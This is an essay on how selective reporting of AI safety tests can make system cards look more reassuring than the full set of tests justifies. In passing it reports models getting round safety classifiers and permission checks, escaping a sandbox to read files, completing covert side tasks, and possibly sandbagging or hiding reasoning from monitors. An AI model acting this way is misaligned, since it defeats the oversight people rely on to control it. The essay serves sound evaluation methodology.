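# Unreported safety tests at AI developers and what they do to published safety claims

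## Safety reports, hidden tests and the look-elsewhere effect

A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the public document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a model it is releasing and what it found. The developer usually runs most of the tests itself and chooses which to publish. If it leaves out the less favourable ones, the published results look stronger than the full set of tests would justify, even if every published figure is accurate.

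Other sciences have faced this problem for decades. Particle physicists search in so many places that chance alone will produce a striking result somewhere. They call this the look-elsewhere effect and have ways of correcting for it. Psychologists worry about the "file drawer", the studies that researchers carried out but never published. Both ideas apply to AI safety testing, though neither fits it exactly.

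### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Outsiders now study such cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at a Norwegian centre, examined how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, without testing any models.

Most of a card consists of evaluations, which are defined tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, each with a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. In one that Anthropic uses, the model answers multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Human experts score 0.221 on average, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. This evaluation tests for a dangerous capability, which is an ability that could do great harm if misused. Other dangerous-capability evaluations cover designing pathogens and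 finding security flaws in software.

Developers also look for misbehaviour, which means a model acting against the wishes of the people it works for, such as by deceiving them or exceeding its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation run on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

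Other tests measure resistance to misuse. Testers try to talk the model into giving harmful help, typically with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around its training to refuse. In one of OpenAI's versions, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes tactics as the conversation goes on. OpenAI gives the attacker a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every one. The published result therefore includes the number of tries, which readers don't have for many other evaluations.

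These results inform release decisions. Developers set thresholds in their safety policies and check whether a new model has crossed them. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold and judged, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached the higher one. It released Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, to the general public and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1.

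OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under OpenAI's own policy. It strengthened its protections in response, and before the launch it announced that a group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first. Whether a test score falls above or below a threshold may therefore change who gets a model and with what protections, although developers also weigh expert judgement and do not release or withhold a model based on one score.

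### Twelve runs and one published score

A team can run the same evaluation in many ways, because a model changes during development. Developers save copies of the model throughout training, called checkpoints, or "snapshots" at Anthropic. Outside testers often work on a checkpoint too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the dangerous abilities of AI models, recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and elsewhere refers to the snapshot it had tested as "Model 3 Early".

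"Configuration" here means everything that can vary when someone runs an evaluation: the checkpoint, the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the safeguards around it, the settings that control randomness in its answers, and the person or program that grades those answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards, so a test of one may not predict how the other will respond.

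Even routine technical choices can affect results. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and that of the company's Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their order. Anthropic published both sets of scores and considered the differences too small to matter for the risk, which seems fair. But a developer that wanted to show either model as the less capable one could have reported only the version of the test that did so. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations nineteen days after publication because it had run the evaluations with a wrong setting.

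Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because testers didn't give it the right tools or enough time. Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. It took several of its published biology scores from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. If testers put in little effort, a low score is poor evidence of what a determined user could get the model to do.

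In an invented example, a team wants to know whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks. It has 100 tasks and has decided that a model that solves at least 50 will need stricter safeguards. The team tests three checkpoints, each with two prompts, and runs each of those combinations with and without a tool for running code, for a total of twelve configurations. Eleven score between 36 and 48. The twelfth, which uses the latest checkpoint, the more careful prompt and the tool, scores 56. The team writes in the system card that the model solved 44 of 100 tasks, below the threshold of 50.

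The sentence is true, but a reader who knew about the other eleven runs would still want to ask about the 56. It may have come from luck or from the only run in which the team elicited the model properly. In the second case, that run is the most informative of the twelve, because an attacker would keep trying prompts until one worked.

None of this shows that the team meant to mislead. It may have regarded the 44 as the standard run and the rest as experiments. Early checkpoints are often not worth reporting, since no customer will use them, and some runs break. Anthropic says that it generally evaluates several checkpoints during training, and that the figures in its card come from the final ones unless it states otherwise. That rule is sensible, but it means that the testing covers more checkpoints than the headline figures do.

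### Chance, and the p-value

Chance is part of the problem, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a different sample of tasks would have given a somewhat different score. If a developer claims that its new model gives harmful answers less often than the old one, some difference between the two scores would have appeared even if the models were equally safe.

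Scientists commonly measure this with a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. In the example, a p-value of 0.03 means that if the two models were equally safe, 3% of such comparisons would show a gap at least this large in the developer's favour. People often misread it as a 3% chance that the claim is wrong. Researchers in many fields treat p-values below 0.05 as noteworthy, a threshold that the statistician Ronald Fisher chose for convenience.

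A 5% threshold accepts one false alarm in twenty. For a single test that may be tolerable. But if a developer compares two equally safe models on 20 independent tests, the chance that all 20 stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The other 64% of the time, at least one test will show a "significant" improvement where none exists. If the developer publishes that one test, the reader sees a p-value below 5% and has no way of telling that it was the likely outcome all along. (Runs on neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent, which changes the arithmetic, but not the direction of the error.)

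### How physicists came to look elsewhere

In the 1960s, physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and many of the particles they announced failed to reappear. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the response back to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Physicists measure the strength of a bump in standard deviations (σ). Chance produces a 4σ bump about once in 32,000 tries, so the field should have expected about three a year from chance alone. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ.

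The same review describes a program from those years called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred others that it had generated from a smooth curve with no particle signal. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the fakes as significant and dismissed all the rest, including his own data.

The search for the Higgs boson is the best-known modern example of the look-elsewhere effect. Theory predicted the particle but not its mass, so physicists at the Large Hadron Collider had to scan a range of masses for an excess of events over the expected background. The ATLAS experiment scanned from 110 to 600 GeV, a unit physicists use for particle masses, and found its largest excess at about 126 GeV.

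Two p-values describe that excess. The local p-value is the chance that background alone would produce an excess at least this large at that one mass. For ATLAS it was about 1 in 600 million (5.9σ). But the experimenters would have been just as excited by an excess at 200 or 400 GeV, so the global p-value is the chance that background alone would produce one at least this strong anywhere in the mass range. It was about 1 in 6 million, a hundred times the local value (5.1σ). *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) gives a quick way to estimate that ratio, called the "trial factor". The Higgs excess remained significant after this correction, but weaker ones often do not. According to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), ATLAS and its sister experiment CMS later both had an excess near 750 GeV, at 3.9σ and 3.4σ, which disappeared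 with more data.

Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, reproduced the error with random data that contained no signal. They divided the data into 25 bins, picked the bin with the largest excess and calculated its p-value as though they had never considered the other 24. The p-values were very inaccurate. When they chose the bin on one set of data and calculated the p-value on a fresh set, the problem disappeared. A safety team could likewise choose its configuration on some tasks and report the score on others.

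How far "elsewhere" extends is partly a matter of judgement. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) lists several defensible ranges even for the Higgs boson, including the masses that earlier experiments had not ruled out and the masses at which the experiment could have seen the particle. One could also count every other search at the laboratory. *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (2026) points out that the count is very hard to make for the collider's whole published record, because it is difficult to establish how many distributions physicists have examined and how the results are related. Grosso and colleagues ask anyone who reports a global p-value to state which "elsewhere" it covers, without insisting on one answer.

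In physics the exciting result is a detection, whereas an AI developer is often glad to report finding no dangerous capability or sabotage. Physicists make no look-elsewhere correction when they rule out a particle at a given mass, because the claim concerns only that mass, and they publish the exclusion for each mass they tested. The same reasoning does not excuse the invented team above from making a correction, because it published one result out of twelve and presented it as a finding about the whole model.

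### The file drawer

The other idea comes from psychology. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Robert Rosenthal (1979) observed that nobody can tell how many studies researchers have conducted but never reported. In the extreme case he described, every effect in a field is imaginary, but one study in twenty still passes the 5% significance test by luck. Journals print only these mistaken results, while the 95% of studies that correctly found nothing sit in file drawers at the laboratories. Rosenthal thought the damage could be estimated, and he offered a way to calculate how many filed studies it would take to overturn a published conclusion.

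The file drawer problem and the look-elsewhere effect both arise when researchers run many tests and report few of them. In a physics scan, one team makes all the comparisons within one study and publishes the range it searched, so any reader can correct for the number of comparisons, or at least argue about the correction. Studies left in file drawers are scattered among researchers who may never have heard of each other, so no one knows how many tests were run in total. These researchers need not have done anything wrong beyond failing to publish.

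An AI developer's unpublished tests resemble both cases. As in the physics scan, one organisation runs most of the tests, often on the same model within a few weeks, and could in principle count them. As with the studies in Rosenthal's file drawers, readers cannot see them. When readers do not know how many tests the developer ran, what a published safety result shows depends on how strong it is. A result as strong as the Higgs excess would still be convincing if the developer had run a hundred other tests. A result that only just passes the 5% significance threshold might be good evidence if it came from the only test, and close to worthless if it was the best of twenty.

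## State the claim and identify the unwelcome result

To count the tests behind a published result, a reader has to know exactly what the developer is claiming, because the claim determines which tests are relevant. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. No single test could refute that, because a poor score on one evaluation can always be weighed against good scores on others. The narrower claim that Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol on a fixed set of coding tasks is easier to check, because rerunning those tasks could contradict it.

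*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a fill-in sentence for stating claims from experiments in which people work with or without AI. The researcher fills in the people or task, the estimated change and its uncertainty, the comparison, and the period, then adds that anything beyond that scope needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the sentence usually goes further than the study did. For a safety evaluation, the blanks would include the configuration, the tasks, the grader, and the older model or threshold used for comparison.

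With the claim in that form, a reader can identify the unfavourable result, which is one that would weaken the safety claim if the developer published it. A "look" is one test of the claim whose result could have been the one reported. Most claims in system cards are null claims ("we found no sign of X"), effect claims ("our safeguard reduces X by this much") or bound claims ("X lies below our threshold"), and the unfavourable result is different for each.

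### Null, effect and bound

Anthropic makes a null claim when it reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A single confirmed case would be unfavourable. A developer that had found one could hardly write that it had found none, but it could word the claim to cover only the tests that came back clean. If some other team at the company had caught a model sandbagging in a separate experiment, a sentence about monitoring would still be true, and most readers would take the wrong message from it. (Nothing suggests that this happened at Anthropic.)

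An effect claim compares two models, or one model with and without a safeguard. For example, OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about eighteenfold. The unfavourable result would be a comparison in which the gap was much smaller or Astra did worse. Leaving out such comparisons makes the improvement look larger or more general than it is, even if some of it is real.

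OpenAI also retired two older prompt-injection evaluations because recent models had saturated them, scoring so high that the tests could no longer tell the models apart. That is a good reason to drop a test, but it also removes the tests that would have shown almost no gain, so the eighteenfold figure is not an average over everything OpenAI has measured.

A bound claim places a model below a threshold, as when Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its higher threshold for biological weapons. The unfavourable result is a score at or above the threshold, or close enough to it to cause doubt. Often the threshold must first be defined more precisely. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of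 attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. A developer claiming that a model is below that level would have to rule out both abilities and say how many systems count as "many" before a test could prove the claim wrong.

Claims that a developer found no evidence of a behavior tend to become claims about the limits of what a model can do. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography, and takes this as a sign that the model's ability to evade monitoring may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, calls the system card's claims about steganography unjustified. The criticism seems right to the extent that the inference depends on how well OpenAI's methods detect hidden reasoning,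 since successful steganography looks like ordinary text. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When finding nothing is good news

In physics, selective reporting favours the most striking result, and a sceptic asks whether chance could have produced it. When a developer would rather find no problem, the sceptic asks instead whether the test would have detected one.

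Medicine has the same reversal. Ioannidis (2024), in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, notes that 96% of biomedical papers that used p-values between 1990 and 2015 claimed at least some significant result, which is the familiar preference for positive findings. But he also sees a growing pattern of "inverse" publication bias, in which negative results are preferred, for example when a study announces that a high-profit drug or vaccine has no significant harms. Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of inverse publication bias in safety outcomes*, explain that selective reporting of a drug's benefits pushes the published estimate away from zero, while selective reporting of its side effects pushes it towards zero. They found signs of the inverse bias in roughly one in seven of the collections of drug-safety trials they examined.

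A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000. An evaluation with 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of catching this at least once, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 tasks. A reader can use the same arithmetic to infer an upper bound from a null claim. If a developer saw no sabotage in 3,000 tasks, and would have recognised it, then the rate on tasks like those is probably below one in 1,000.

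The relevant behaviour can be rare. Anthropic's own monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An evaluation with 300 tasks would have at most about a 3% chance of detecting something that happens once in 10,000 times.

Selective reporting makes low power worse, because the tests least likely to find a problem are the most likely to be published. This differs from physics, where such selection favours the luckiest result. Suppose a model does engage in sabotage, and its developer has a thorough test that detects sabotage 90% of the time and a cursory one that detects it 10% of the time. If the developer publishes only clean results, it will publish the thorough test's result one time in ten and the cursory test's nine times in ten. Across many such models, readers would see nine clean results from cursory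 tests for every one from a thorough test.

Published safety claims can be biased even when nobody hides a result. A team will naturally look for faults in a test after an alarming score, but may not after a reassuring one. In an evaluation of whether a model could run an online influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic published the score but classed it as inconclusive, because the evaluation seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but the targets would also have been simulated if the score had been low, and a reader may wonder whether Anthropic would have called that result inconclusive too.

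A safety test's power to detect problems can also fall as models improve. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its visible reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A clean monitoring result is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for one less able to avoid detection.

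### "No significant difference"

Claims about effects can hide the same problem. Astra scored worse than Sol on one category of image tests, hateful content, and OpenAI notes that the regression is not statistically significant. Chance could plausibly explain the drop, but a real regression hasn't been ruled out.

Researchers often confuse failing to find a difference with showing that there is none. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* reports that Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a failure to find a significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand.

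In an invented example, an old model gives harmful answers to 20 of 500 prompts (4.0%) and a new model to 27 of another 500 (5.4%). The p-value is about 0.3, so the developer reports no significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.8 percentage points lower for the new model to 3.6 points higher. The new model could be giving almost twice as many harmful answers as the old one, and this test is too small to rule that out.

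The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to do this with "two one-sided tests". The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say two percentage points in either direction. The method then assumes that a difference at least that large exists, whereas an ordinary test assumes that there is no difference. One test is used to reject a true difference of two points or more in one direction, and the other does the same for the opposite direction. If both succeed, the researcher may conclude that any remaining difference is too small to matter. In practice, the researcher checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 points.

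A developer usually needs only one half of this procedure, because it doesn't need to rule out that the new model is much safer. Checking only that something isn't worse by more than a set margin is called non-inferiority testing. Doctors use it, for example, to test whether a simpler operation works about as well as the standard one. In the invented example, the interval reaches 3.6 points, beyond the two-point margin, so the developer has not shown non-inferiority. Suppose it instead uses 5,000 prompts for each model and finds rates of 4.0% and 4.6%. The difference is again not significant, with a p-value of about 0.14, but the interval now reaches only 1.3 points, which is within the margin. An ordinary significance test would have led to the same sentence in the system card both times, while the non-inferiority test distinguishes a model that may be considerably worse from one that is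 at most slightly worse.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, stress that researchers should state the margin prominently and justify it. For generic medicines, drug regulators conventionally require the interval for the ratio between the two drugs' average levels to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. A safety team would have to argue for its own margin, based on how much extra harm is tolerable. When no such argument is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. That may be reasonable in psychology, but in safety testing it would allow teams with smaller budgets to use wider margins. Stricter margins require more observations. By Lakens's calculations for comparing two averages, ruling out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 430 observations in each group, and ruling out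 half that difference takes about 1,700.

Reversing the burden of proof makes it harder for a small test to show equivalence, but not for an insensitive one. If a misconfigured tool makes every model fail every task, the old and new models will look equivalent, and more data will only strengthen the false conclusion. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* calls this a lack of "assay sensitivity". A safety team can check for it by running the evaluation on a model it has deliberately trained to misbehave. A developer that runs twenty non-inferiority tests and publishes the one that passed is in the same position as the physicists, with a welcome result that chance may have produced. Ioannidis's other example of inverse publication bias is the non-inferiority trial that finds an expensive new drug not much worse than an older, cheaper one.

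### When more attempts make the report more cautious

Extra test runs do not always make the developer look better. In a dangerous-capability test, the cautious figure to report is the highest score testers obtained. If the hypothetical team with the twelve configurations had promised to publish its highest score, it would have reported 56. A thirteenth run might have raised that figure but couldn't have lowered it.

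OpenAI's rule that a model must withstand every one of a set number of jailbreak attempts works the same way, and the number of attempts can matter a lot. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compiles public safety results for ten models and converts them to a common scale on which 1 is best. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 0.95 for resisting a single attempt and 0.37 for resisting 100, though the underlying tests differed, so the comparison is rough. The paper includes a directly reported 100-attempt figure for only two of the ten models and cautions against extrapolating one from a single-attempt result.

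The highest reported score misleads readers about what testers achieved only if the testers left out a higher one, as the invented team did when it published 44. It may still underestimate what an attacker could achieve, because attackers may have more time or better ideas. The highest of many noisy runs can also be partly luck, which may lead the developer to add safeguards the model didn't need. When a threshold is meant to prevent catastrophe, that mistake is usually less harmful than omitting safeguards the model did need.

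All this assumes that the developer would prefer a low score. But it can also sell cybersecurity skill, and Anthropic advertises Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models in that field. When a developer uses a high score to show how useful a model is to defenders, low scores are the unfavourable ones, and reporting only the highest score from many runs is no longer cautious. Whether readers should ask about unreported high scores or unreported low ones therefore depends on the claim.

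### Are safety evaluations hypothesis tests at all?

A safety engineer might object that none of these statistical methods fit, because much testing is exploratory. People probe a model to find faults and fix them, without a hypothesis or a planned number of attempts, and they seldom calculate p-values. In a review of 445 benchmark articles, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Tomek and colleagues also consider yes-or-no significance rules potentially inappropriate for exploratory work, and the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favour estimates and graded evidence over labelling results "significant" or "not significant".

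The objection is correct about discoveries. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. That single observation shows this can happen, with no need for a statistical test. If the partner had run a thousand uneventful tests first, they would matter only for estimating how often it happens.

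The argument is much less convincing for reassuring claims. A developer that writes that a model is below a threshold, or safer than its predecessor, is drawing a general conclusion from a limited set of tests, whether or not it calls that conclusion a hypothesis. Selection distorts plain averages as easily as p-values. If a team measures the rate of harmful answers in twelve configurations and publishes the lowest, the published rate will tend to be too low for the model in general, even though no significance test was used. Dropping the yes-or-no verdict is often wise, but readers still need to know which results the team chose from.

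### Which way does the bias run?

Selective reporting may also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Alarming findings attract attention, and a researcher who spends a month failing to break a well-known model's safeguards probably won't get a paper out of it. Ulurmak and Kurban say that successful attacks are attractive to publish, while failed attacks, and the effort that went into tuning the successful ones, may never be reported. They think developers can face the opposite pressure, to emphasise the defences they evaluated and omit results that are difficult to disclose. They would treat neither attack papers nor developers' safety reports as a complete and unbiased record.

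That fits the definition in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, under which publication bias exists whenever a study's chance of reaching the literature depends on its results. The definition does not specify the direction of the bias. To find it, a reader has to ask who decided what to publish and which result that person would have preferred.

The two biases are unlikely to cancel out. An attack paper may exaggerate how often its attack succeeds, but the attack still works. A developer's null claim may rest on weak tests, and unpublished failed attacks by university researchers would strengthen it only if those researchers had tried the same kind of attack on the same model and safeguards.

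Developers publish some unfavourable results about their own models. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models. Such admissions may make the rest of a card more believable, but readers still can't know from them how many other unfavourable results there were. A developer could publish several mild ones while holding back a serious one. When a developer claims that a model is safe, the first concern is still unreported results that would have made it look less safe.

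## Count the tests behind a published result

A run counts as a look if the team would have reported a good result from it. A run that crashed halfway doesn't count, and neither does a run on an early checkpoint whose results nobody would have put in a system card. A run with a second prompt counts if the team decided which prompt was "standard" after seeing both scores. If the team decided beforehand, the second score may still be worth publishing, but leaving it out doesn't bias the first.

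### Where looks come from

The hypothetical team with twelve configurations varied the checkpoint, the prompt and the tools, and varying any one of these can add to the number of tests. A developer might test the last five checkpoints for deception and report the one that happened to deceive least. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) catalogues such choices and points out that they multiply. A dozen prompt wordings, three models and four settings for randomness make 144 combinations.

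Changing the grader can produce a new result from old runs. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how people use them, logs such changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Until October 2026, it used simple rules to decide whether a model had botched a command. The rules marked some correct commands as failures and missed some real errors, so Arena replaced them with an AI model. It changed the scoring formula at the same time and reported that many models had shifted. Arena explained these changes publicly, but a developer that regrades its tests in private can keep whichever grader it prefers.

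The number of possible scores also depends on how a team defines success. If a model gets ten attempts at each task, the team may count the task as solved when the model succeeds at least once, usually, or every time. With two graders and these three definitions, the team's twelve runs yield 72 possible scores, so there can be far more looks at the data than runs.

Teams can also change which tasks count. In 2025 Arena narrowed its coding category to exclude prompts that only resembled code, and applied the new rule to old votes. The change was sensible, but a safety team that drops "ambiguous" tasks after seeing the scores has analyzed its results twice, once with those tasks and once without.

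Stopping rules are easier to overlook. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer testing an unreleased model may withdraw it before its rating settles, but nobody can halt the test of a public model. A developer could therefore drop a variant that starts badly. Stopping early because the results look good causes a similar problem. A team that checks for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

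Teams also repeat runs when they suspect a bug. Suppose a model's true score lies exactly on a danger threshold, so that half of all runs land above it by chance. If the team looks for bugs only when a run scores above the threshold, and then reports the rerun instead, it will report a score below the threshold three times out of four, even if every bug it finds is real.

### The garden of forking paths

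Some relevant analyses leave no record because nobody ran them. In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) describe researchers who run a single analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. They distinguish this from "fishing", which means running many analyses and reporting the best. They think accusations of fishing have confused the debate, because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that they have nothing to correct for.

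One of their examples is a study of whether men's upper-body strength affects their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers reported that the link depended on the men's socioeconomic status. Among the American participants, this result was not significant on the questionnaire used in Denmark. The researchers noted that two questions were unreliable in the United States, removed them, and got a significant result. The reason for removing them may well be sound, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have removed them if the full questionnaire had given a significant result.

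Suppose a safety team compares two equally safe models on two independent sets of prompts. It sees from the averages that one set separates the models better, thinks of a good reason why that set is more realistic, and runs a significance test at the 5% level on that set alone. Although the team has run only one test, its chance of a false alarm is almost 10%, the same as if it had tested both sets and reported the more significant result.

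A p-value gives the chance of a result this extreme across imagined repetitions of the study. Gelman and Loken argue that it therefore already depends on data nobody saw. Anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about how they would have analysed the data in those repetitions, even if it may seem unfair to criticise people for what they would have done.

This makes an exact count impossible, even for the team. But a reader can establish which choices the team had fixed before it saw any results. This matters most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. If a safeguard cuts harmful answers from 40% to 2% across thousands of prompts, few reasonable choices of analysis would make the improvement disappear. A fall from 4% to 3% on 500 prompts could easily depend on how the team chose to analyze the results.

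### Better models and luckier measurements

A developer that ran a test 50 times may not have inflated its result, because developers also test to improve their models. The effect of those 50 runs depends on what changed between them.

Suppose first that a developer tests the same finished model five times and publishes the lowest rate of harmful answers. The five rates differ only by chance, so a new test would probably give a higher rate. Choosing the lowest rate therefore makes the model look safer without reducing harm to anyone.

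If a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest rate of harmful answers, that version probably is safer than the average of the five. But luck usually helps lower the winner's measured rate, so the version looks somewhat safer than it is. This exaggeration is smaller when the real differences between versions are large compared with the measurement error, and measuring the winner again on fresh tasks removes it. Even then, a broader claim, such as that the developer's new training method produces models this safe, remains inflated because the result comes from the best of five models rather than a typical one.

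In the remaining case, the developer finds a fault, changes the model and tests again. The earlier scores belong to models that no longer exist, and omitting them does not by itself inflate the final score. A developer that goes through 49 faulty versions before reaching a sound one has used testing as intended. This defence holds only if the final test uses tasks that the developer did not use when making the repairs.

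### How a test set wears out

Earlier tests often influence the published result. In an invented example, a team tests its model on 200 jailbreak prompts, and the model gives harmful help on 20 of them. Engineers read those 20 conversations, adjust the training and test again on the same prompts. The failures fall to nine, then three, then none. Although the team publishes all four scores, the final zero shows little about other jailbreaks, because the engineers adjusted the training to fix failures on these 200. On 200 new prompts of the same kind, the model might fail a dozen times.

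*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a test set gives a valid estimate of a model's performance only while the model is independent of it. Researchers who list their models before testing any of them can correct for the number of models on the list. But if they use earlier scores to design each new model, information about the test set leaks into the models, and the usual corrections no longer apply.

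Designing each test after seeing the previous scores can, in theory, inflate the final score much more than testing models chosen in advance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst case for models that sort items into two classes. After *k* such tests on the same *n* items, the final score can be too high by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), which is on the order of ten percentage points for 100 tests on 10,000 items. For 100 models chosen in advance, the error grows with the logarithm of their number and is on the order of two points. The worst case requires someone to exploit the scores deliberately, and it is milder when there are many classes.

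In practice, researchers have found much less damage than they feared. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that thousands of papers have used to test image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped, but models that gained a percentage point on the old set gained more than a point on the new one. If later models had merely adapted to the old photographs, they would have gained less on the new set. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recalls how surprising this was and mentions a similar result from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where rankings on the data used for public leaderboards were a very good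 guide to rankings on data the site had kept back.

These findings are evidence against assuming that every reused test is worthless, but they are less reassuring for safety tests. Kaggle's competitors got scores back from the public leaderboard, while a safety team can read the failed conversations and train against them. The findings also mainly concern how models rank against each other. A developer that claims to be below a danger threshold needs the score itself to be accurate, and on ImageNet the scores did change.

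The standard remedy is a held-out set, meaning tasks that the people improving the model never see. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies this idea to an AI agent that looks for ways to correct misbehaviour in models. For each type of misbehaviour, the agent tries to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests in three ways, so that a fix for one trick isn't enough. The researchers then use a benchmark the agent has never seen to check whether the fix generalises. They also run a few ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following to check that the fix hasn't made the model less capable.

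A held-out set also becomes less reliable if the team keeps consulting it and acting on the answers. Dwork and colleagues devised a way to slow this down. The team works on its own practice data and submits each idea to a program that has sole access to the held-out data. If the results on the two sets agree, the program only confirms that they do; otherwise, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added. Each answer reveals so little that the team can test a very large number of ideas before the held-out set becomes unreliable, as long as most of those ideas give similar results on both sets.

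### How outsiders counted 27 private models

Outsiders can occasionally work out how many unpublished tests a developer has run. The best-documented case comes from a chatbot ranking, not a safety test, and the developers wanted high scores.

On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time. Developers could test unreleased models there under code names, then decide which to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much this mattered in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

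Their data covered two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the private models, they wrote a program that took part in about 5,800 comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the rankings. They traced 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. They found ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta.

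The method has weaknesses. One code-named model identified itself as Meta's 73 times, but others did so only once. Models can also misidentify their origins, and several that identified themselves as ChatGPT belonged to a project by Arena's own researchers. Still, Singh and colleagues regard their count as very conservative because it covers the main leaderboard but not the specialised ones. They also found 14 private models they could not trace to any developer.

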